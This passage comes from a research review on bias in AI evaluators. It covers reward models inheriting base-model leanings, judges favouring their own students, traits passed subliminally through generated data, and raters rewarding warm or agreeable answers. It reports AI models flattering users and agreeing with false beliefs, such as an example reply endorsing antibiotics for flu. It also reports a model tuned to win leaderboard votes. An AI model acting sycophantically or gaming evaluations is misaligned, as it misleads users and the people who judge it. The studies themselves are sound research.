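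where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $a$ is a scale factor and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. Christian and colleagues weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever write dominate the ranking. With Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models tested, from 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap generally grew with size.

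The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained reward models from one Gemma model and one Llama model, using the same preference data and training settings. The gap between the resulting reward models was widest early in training, narrowed over the first third and then stayed about constant. Training on more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs for it to fade. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and there the gap remained at the largest amount of data tested. A gap also remained in another developer's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though that developer used a method designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities.

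A reward model is supposed to predict what raters would choose, so it can be wrong even on a question with no correct answer, such as "the greatest thing ever". These two learned from the same choices, so where they rank the answers differently, at least one of them is wrong about the raters. The preference data probably contains little information about how raters would rank love and freedom, and the rankings would then depend on the model each reward model started from.

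If a producer and its reward model both start from Gemma, the reward model can't easily correct a leaning they share. Reward models built from different base models would at least disagree about it. The evidence covers only one-word answers and a few dimensions of value, so it doesn't show how much inherited leanings affect the scores of full-length answers. Christian and colleagues mention earlier work in which near-optimal answers of up to nine tokens followed the same pattern.

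### Text written by the judge or its relatives

Models also inherit biases from each other through training data. Many developers fine-tune a small model on answers written by a larger one, and may later use that larger model or a relative of it as the judge. Li and colleagues call the judge's resulting favouritism towards the small model *preference leakage*. They measured it in experiments with Mistral and Qwen student models, and found that it weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

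They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Two students then competed on standard questions, with both of their teachers as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when teacher $j$ is the judge, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

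$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40 percent. Each student averages 50 percent, and the 60 percent from its own judge is 20 percent higher than that average, so the score is 20 percent. If both judges agree about who wins, the score is zero.

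To vary the relationship between judge and writer, Li and colleagues used the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, where favouritism was already strong:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's text, on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's text, on different prompts | 22.3% |
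| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The middle rows are the most surprising. One Mistral model was trained on the judge's text and a second on the first model's text, yet the judge favoured the second almost as much as it favoured a direct student. A developer could therefore train a model that picks up a judge's habits without knowing that the judge had contributed to the dataset. Family membership mattered much less, and an older model from the same company showed little favouritism. These figures come from one pair of teachers, so they are better evidence of how the effect weakens than of how common it is.

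Much of what passes from teacher to student is visible style. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small text classifier correctly picked a student's teacher out of three 82 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers without changing their content. For GPT and Gemini, neutralising style cut the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and neutralising format cut it to 9.8 percent. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good.

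The score shows that each judge favours its own student, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. In a smaller test with human labels, which comes closer to measuring error, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students' answers to better ones more often than it made the opposite mistake, by about 18 points.

How the student learns also matters. The score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent when Li and colleagues trained students on the teachers' choices between two answers instead of on text the teachers had written. Choices reveal less of a teacher's style than whole answers do. But those students learned from one fixed set of choices, whereas in reinforcement learning the evaluator scores new answers throughout training.

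### Traits carried by meaningless data

A careful reader could notice style, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found that generated text can also carry traits unrelated to its content, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers then also preferred owls. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

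Blank and colleagues explain this with *steering vectors*. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed vector to them can shift the model's behaviour in a consistent direction. The owl prompt acts much like such a vector. It changes what the teacher says about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it writes in its output. A student with the same weights can best imitate that output by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the fondness for owls. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

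This would also explain why a shared starting model matters, because different models represent the same concept differently. Blank and colleagues tested vectors for ten traits in Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another maker. Adding a trait's vector to a model helped it predict numbers it had written under that trait. But OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

Other teams have reproduced the effect, but it varies by model and by preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Ministral. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. When the teacher favoured certain animals,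 the student became less likely to name them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves computing resources during fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed most strongly at intermediate sizes of this addition and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also largely disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training. Cloud's team did find it in OpenAI's models, but they used a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those results are an exception.

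The requirement for a shared starting model also has exceptions. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still found some transfer between model families, though it was noisier. Within one family, 2 of the 16 intended animals stood out from every alternative with 1,000 examples, and 14 did with 40,000. A check on a small sample of generated data could therefore miss a trait that appears in full-scale training.

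Traits seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which traits passed between different architectures through natural text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used that group's method on preference data. The method gives a teacher model a prompt describing a trait and measures how much the prompt raises the teacher's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It then selects the pairs where the rise is large. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in the teacher's base model and in four unrelated models. The teacher didn't write any of this data, so choosing which comparisons a student sees can be enough to pass on a trait.

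*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an evaluator can pass a bias to the model it scores. Student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables and learned only from the scores of a judge with a hidden preference for one animal. The study compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's favourite animal, across 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animals. In 17 of these combinations, the student's preference moved towards the judge's, after correction for the number of tests. The transfer stopped when Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

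These shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 percent, often with no measurable change in which animal the student named. The students were small models, and the reward was the exact probability the judge assigned to each list, which carries more information than the grades most LLM judges give. However, Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these dispositions did show up in the students' answers.

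The transfer again depended on the judge and student sharing a base model. Judges built on the other student's model family scored lists differently according to their favourite animal, and their scores changed the student. But the lists they favoured did not move the student towards that animal, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Switching to an unrelated judge is therefore a reasonable defence against traits hidden in numbers, but it probably gives less protection when the training data is ordinary language.

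### Its own answers, better answers or familiar answers

A judge can favour a model's answers even if it played no part in training that model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues had language models compare news summaries. The models rated their own summaries above others that human raters considered equally good, and they could identify their own more often than chance. Fine-tuning that made a model better or worse at recognising its own text changed its self-preference in proportion. This suggested that judges favour a text because they recognise it as theirs.

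A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, in which case the preference is correct. Researchers have tried to separate merit from favouritism by checking the judge's choices against an outside standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one has clearly made a mistake. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. Those three models have biases too, and this method counts any error they share with the judge as merit.

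Even when a question has a known right answer, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it is weak on that question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controlled for this by subtracting the judge's preference for other models' wrong answers. When the researchers repeated four earlier experiments with this control, on a total of 37,448 comparisons, 10.4 percent of the measured bias remained.

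The remainder varied by test. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65 percent probability of being the better answer, compared with about 42 percent for other models' wrong answers. Larger models generally showed a stronger preference for their own work. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 instead favored other models, choosing their inferior summaries about two thirds of the time and its own about half the time.

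If some of the other models were related to the judge, the judge may have favoured their answers too, and this control would then subtract part of the bias. The control is also more useful for explaining the judge's mistakes than for deciding whether to trust it, because a judge that doesn't especially favour its own answers can still reward the producer's mistakes.

*Who Judges Matters* tested directly whether judge models favour other models from their own family. It used a large and a small model from each of four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and no judge saw its own text. Measuring how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the others does not separate favouritism from answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

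The study instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 percent from the other three. Yi's received 49.7 percent from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others. A related judge added 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. This advantage did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons, although the two human raters agreed on only about two thirds of the items they labelled.

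Familiarity seems to be part of the explanation. *Who Judges Matters* measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as probable per token as text from the others. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because predictable text may also share a style, structure or belief with the judge. But familiarity fits the evidence on preference leakage better than recognition does, since the judges in that work favoured their students' answers without being able to identify them.

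Some self-preference therefore remains after good controls, though less than early studies suggested, and a judge can show it without recognizing the text as its own. If familiarity is the main cause, hiding the author's name will not reduce the bias. Choosing a judge from another company will reduce it only if the producer's text is less familiar to that judge.

### The same web text

Evaluator independence is hard to guarantee because nearly all large language models learn from large collections of web pages. Two companies that never exchange models or data may still train their models on the same encyclopedia articles, forum posts and popular myths.

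Researchers have rarely measured this overlap directly, because outsiders seldom know what text a model learned from. Li and colleagues assumed an overlap within model families but did not measure it. Christian and colleagues traced a bias back to pretrained models but did not identify the texts that caused it.

The main indirect evidence is that models from different makers choose the same wrong answers much more often than chance predicts. Shared text would explain this, but so would tempting wrong options, training data written by the same few chatbots, or a common reliance on human ratings. These causes may be hard to tell apart in future, because chatbot-written text is now on the web and can enter the next round of pretraining.

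Models trained on shared text can still have different biases. Gemma and Llama both learned largely from the web but lean in different directions on love and freedom. However, comparing two models can only reveal the leanings on which they differ. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the top answers of both groups of reward models. That shared preference could come from web text, the raters or a sensible view of what matters in life, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

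A better test would be to train several models from scratch on collections of text that overlap by known amounts, keep everything else the same, and measure how often the models make the same mistakes. If shared mistakes increased with the overlap, developers could estimate how much independence they would gain from an evaluator trained on different text.

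## Do human raters favour warm and agreeable answers?

Human raters tend to prefer the more agreeable of two answers, usually by a modest margin that depends on who is rating and what they are judging. Averaging more ratings won't cancel a preference that most raters share. But agreeing is sometimes correct, so this preference is not necessarily an error.

### Three replies about a medicine

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has caught flu two days before her sister's wedding and is taking leftover antibiotics to kill the virus. She is right that flu is a virus, but antibiotics won't kill it because they act on bacteria.

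A warm reply might express sympathy about the wedding, explain that antibiotics do nothing against a virus, and suggest asking a pharmacist what would help. A plain reply might just confirm that flu is a virus and add that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A sycophantic reply might read, in full, "Correct. The antibiotics will clear it."

*Warmth* is a friendly and supportive manner, and the warm reply here also corrects the user. The plain reply isn't warm, but it contains warranted agreement because it confirms the part she got right. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or validating the user when the situation calls for correction, as the last reply does without being friendly. Real sycophantic replies are often friendly too, so it is easy to measure warmth and report it as sycophancy.

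A rater who prefers the warm reply to the plain one gives up no accuracy and may be right that it would help her more, but preferring the sycophantic reply to either of the others is a mistake that could harm her. If a dataset records only that the more supportive answer won, researchers can't use it to tell these two preferences apart.

### Matching the user's beliefs

The best-known early evidence came from Anthropic's own preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features:

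$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. As in reward-model training, $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much feature $i$ matters when the other features are equal. The regression is Bayesian, meaning it starts from an assumption (here, that every weight is probably close to zero) and revises it using the data.

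If two answers differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, the answer with that feature wins about 56 percent of the time instead of 50 ($\sigma(0.24) \approx 0.56$). The largest effects in the data were about this size. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though its exact rank changed with the set-up. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

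A six-point shift is small in any one comparison, but human choices seem to reflect many small influences. Together, the 23 features correctly predicted 71.3 percent of unseen choices, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data.

The regression controls for truthfulness, so if GPT-4 judged truthfulness correctly, users often being right doesn't fully explain the result. The feature also combines matching a user's beliefs, which can be false, with matching her preferences, which an assistant should usually respect. For example, writing a short email for a user who asked for one matches her preferences but isn't flattery.

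Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 common misconceptions. Each prompt stated one as the user's own view, and the possible replies either corrected the user or agreed. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because a preference model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The preference model behind Claude 2 rated the agreeing replies above bare corrections 95 percent of the time. Part of that gap must be due to detail, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the mistake, the preference model usually rated them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time.

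Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that explained the error. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They probably lacked the knowledge to recognise a well-written falsehood, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not supply that knowledge. A wish to have their own views confirmed is a less likely explanation, because none of them was the user who held the false belief.

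### When the user deserves agreement

Three years later, a group at Meta studied whether the agreement with the user was warranted. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. The first dataset was HH-RLHF. The second was votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. In the third, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

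An LLM judge gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It also scored every answer for agreeability, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The main measure is the margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9 percent and equally agreeable in the rest, so the margin is 10.6 points.

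| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Because many pairs tied on agreeability, the overall margins understate the preference for agreeable answers. Among pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 56 percent for the strongest features in Sharma and colleagues' regression, although this study, unlike the regression, did not hold an answer's other qualities fixed.

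Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the claim that raters teach models to flatter. If raters simply liked agreement, they would also reward it when the user is wrong. In HH-RLHF, the margin falls from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones, and in Community Alignment it reverses. The study also found that preferred answers wrongly agreed with the user only slightly more often than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally often in Community Alignment.

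This argument fits Chatbot Arena poorly. The margin there is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid claims of either kind in the table. It also grows from 7.8 points when little depends on the claim to 16.3 when much does, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9. So in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own questions, raters do seem to reward agreement in some of the cases where it is most likely to do harm.

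Even if raters reward agreement only when users are right, a reward model might learn to favour agreement itself. This could happen if most users in a dataset are right, because agreeable answers would then usually win and agreement is easier to detect than truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their audit of the preference data did not train any models, so it cannot show whether this happens.

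An audit of preferences also cannot show how much of a model's sycophancy comes from raters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced three openly documented models through training and found that most of the models' sycophancy was present before preference training began.

The labels in the Meta study also come from an LLM judge. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 test examples, and two other LLM judges found margins in the same direction. But if the judge makes the same error as the user, it will label the false claim valid and count the flattery as deserved. The study would then understate the problem for misconceptions that people and models share.

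### Warmth counted as sycophancy

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another study of preference data, comes closer to attributing sycophancy to the raters. It broadens the definition of sycophancy from agreement with stated beliefs to protection of the user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. Three of its measures apply to single replies: *validation* (affirming the user's feelings or perspective), *indirectness* (hedging instead of giving clear guidance) and *framing* (accepting the user's premise without question).

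They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The figures are the percentages of answers that showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38 | 33 | 5 | 4 |
| Indirectness | 58 | 54 | 47 | 41 |
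| Framing | 18 | 19 | 55 | 55 |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy. But they found no significant difference for framing, the measure that would best detect the mistake about antibiotics. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's ratings instead of people's.

*FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, objects that *ELEPHANT* counts warmth as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT*'s validation score goes up when a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, so the sympathetic reply to the woman with flu would count against the model despite its correction. *FIGS* used GPT-5.6 Luna to write cold replies meant to score as low as possible on all three measures. These replies passed both *ELEPHANT* and the *FIGS* test for sycophancy, but most failed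 a separate test of whether a reply offered a suitable amount of validation.

The *ELEPHANT* comparison is therefore better evidence that raters like warmth and hedging than that they like having their mistakes confirmed. This is compatible with the Meta study, which found a weak preference in HH-RLHF for agreement with invalid claims.

Online advisers, at least, do not write in the style they prefer to read. Cheng and colleagues looked at answers to general requests for advice and found validation in 72 percent of those from language models and 22 percent of those from humans, who were mostly Reddit users or newspaper columnists. Imitating human advice would therefore produce much less validation than the models show.

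### Advice about one's own quarrels

Preference records show which answer people preferred, but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read one reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done.

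The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
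| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. After a sycophantic reply, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75 percent after a critical one. If the criterion is real benefit to the user, and an apology was due, these quality ratings contain a criterion-relevant bias, because the reply that left people less willing to put things right received the higher score.

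The experiment on tone separates warmth from agreement more cleanly than the preference data can. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend without changing its content, so some participants read warm criticism and others read neutral approval. Tone had no significant effect on how participants rated the reply's quality or on their willingness to return. It affected only how moral the adviser seemed, and that effect depended on whether the reply was sycophantic. These participants rewarded agreement, and a friendly tone did little to make up for its absence.

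The comparison is harsher than most real choices between answers. In the live chat, the critical model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Many people would rate such responses lower even if they had no special taste for flattery.

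None of the experiments had a neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. The live study also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and approval may have been the better answer for them. The experiments are clear evidence that people prefer approval to condemnation, but weaker evidence on whether they prefer approval to a tactful correction.

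### Whether people notice

The experiments suggest that many raters do not notice this bias, so better instructions might not easily correct it. After the live chats, participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair" and said it gave honest assessments. Cheng and colleagues report in the earlier version that these participants mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical model.

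This finding comes from an analysis of participants' written impressions, and nobody asked them directly whether the model was flattering them. Each participant also saw replies from only one model. The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, and participants might have noticed these omissions if they had seen both models' replies side by side.

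In one experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. The more objective they thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply strengthened their belief that they were in the right and reduced their willingness to make amends. Participants rated the same text lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI authorship does not protect people from this influence. In training, a rater who is sceptical of AI can therefore still reward an answer that flatters them.

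### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena offers a field test because it ranks models by the votes of visitors who haven't been told to look for warmth. In April 2025, the site's operator, LMArena, published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. The analysis used a Gemini model to classify the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It then added tone and the number of emojis to a regression that already included length and formatting.

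Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. These raw win rates overstate the effect of tone, because very positive answers also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. Adding length and formatting to the regression lowered the coefficient for a very positive tone from 0.042 to 0.029. Length had a coefficient of 0.238. Emojis had almost no effect once the other features were in the model.

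Very negative answers beat negative ones in 65 percent of the contests between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask for abuse, for instance by telling the model to "roast" them, and favour a model that does so.

The tone labels are also hard to separate from the content. LMArena published a sample answer for each tone. The "very negative" sample answers a question about the second time Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. It correctly says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The "negative" sample scolds the user over the wording of a riddle about siblings, then gets the answer wrong. People who vote against such answers could dislike the coldness, being corrected, or the mistakes. Chen and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational and that tone may be correlated with quality.

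Controlling for style nevertheless changes the ranking. When LMSYS (2024), the group that started the Arena, controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. When Chen and colleagues later also controlled for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

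The Maverick entry shows how a developer can use this knowledge. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version reached second place in April 2025, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released the public version, users noticed that it did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the votes.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed its rules. It said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview Willison also quotes that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

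The episode is good evidence that a developer can raise a model's votes by tuning it to voters' tastes, but weaker evidence about which taste mattered. Meta did not say what it had changed, and the regression suggests that the emojis people noticed probably did not win the votes. The episode also does not show that the experimental version agreed with users' mistakes more often than the released one.

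### Who rates, and what they have to judge

These studies disagree partly because they recorded different kinds of judgement. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users who ask their own questions and choose the answer they prefer. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user and chose the more helpful reply. Community Alignment recruited people in several countries to study differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this may have led them to judge answers more critically. The margins on invalid moral claims fall in the same order, from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

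In the experiments on quarrels, participants who only imagined being in the wrong favoured sycophantic replies in their quality ratings at least as much as participants who discussed their own conflicts. Imagining themselves in the user's place may therefore be enough to bias raters towards flattery, even when their own conduct is not in question. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions did not take on the user's role, but they still chose some sycophantic replies, probably because they could not tell that the replies were false. Raters with no stake in the answer avoid one source of error, but they still need to know the subject.

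How much raters appear to favour agreeable answers also depends on which answers they compare. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70 percent of pairs, so raters had few chances to reward agreeability. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, whose answers can differ in knowledge, length and tone. The datasets differ in raters, questions and answers, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the difference in margins.

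The question raters are asked may be the easiest thing to change. Cheng and colleagues asked about the quality of a reply, and Arena voters choose the better answer, so both leave raters free to count feeling supported as part of quality. A developer who wants accuracy can ask about it separately, and can ask someone able to judge it. The woman with flu is the best judge of whether a reply was kind, but her mistaken belief about antibiotics makes her a poor judge of its accuracy. A pharmacist could rate the medical advice without sharing her mistake.

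## How does a taste for warmth pass from ratings into models?

Raters' preference for warmth reaches a model in two steps. A reward model learns from their choices how to score answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Either step can strengthen or weaken the preference, so knowing that raters modestly prefer warmth is not enough to predict how the trained model will behave. When the evaluator is an LLM judge, the preference can also come from the judge or its rubric, with no rater involved.

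### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn paired choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88 percent. Reward models are usually trained to produce the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable under this formula.

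Suppose raters choose as if an answer's score were 1.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × warmth, where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Score | Chance of beating the blunt correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Warm and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Very warm and wrong | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Gushing and wrong | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 73% |
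| Very warm and correct | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 82% |

These raters give accuracy three times the weight of warmth. A reward model that has learned their weights perfectly gives a wrong answer with three units of warmth the same score as the blunt correct one, and a wrong answer with five units gets a higher score. Someone auditing the raters' choices might still be reassured, because the raters pick the blunt correct answer over the warm wrong one 73 percent of the time.

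The last row shows that warmth and accuracy need not conflict, because a correct answer always scores higher than an equally warm wrong one. Warmth displaces accuracy when the producer can't produce the right answer and can raise its score only with a friendlier tone, or when a correction would make the reply less warm.

Real raters might also find five units of warmth cloying. If the preference data contains few gushing answers, the data gives the reward model little evidence of where raters stop liking more warmth, and the model may keep adding points for warmth well beyond that level.

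### What reward models favour

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result into a plain version, so that both answers showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across five features, the preferences of four reward models differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4 percent of pairs.

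The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as the human majority did, or slightly less often, but they disagreed with that majority on 40.6 percent of the pairs. Comparing only overall rates would have missed this disagreement, because two groups can choose flattery equally often but in different conversations.

The LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. These figures measure flattery more than sycophancy, though. For example, one sample reply about the benefits of exercise gushes over the user's "insightful question" but doesn't endorse anything false.

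Some of the other biases seem to grow when a reward model learns from human choices. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other answer had none. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models use such features as shortcuts. For example, a list often accompanies a well-organised answer and is easier to detect than good organisation.

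The researchers then gave the reward models extra training pairs in which a good answer ranked above an exaggerated version of a worse one. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5 percent, but for flattery it rose to 44.4 percent. The reward models had already chosen flattery less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose it even less often.

A second study, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), used correct answers as the standard instead of people's choices. The researchers gave five reward models questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and kept only the questions on which a model scored the correct option highest. They then added a user's suggestion to each question and checked which option scored highest.

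| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, small Qwen | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, larger Qwen | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama | 31% | 89% |
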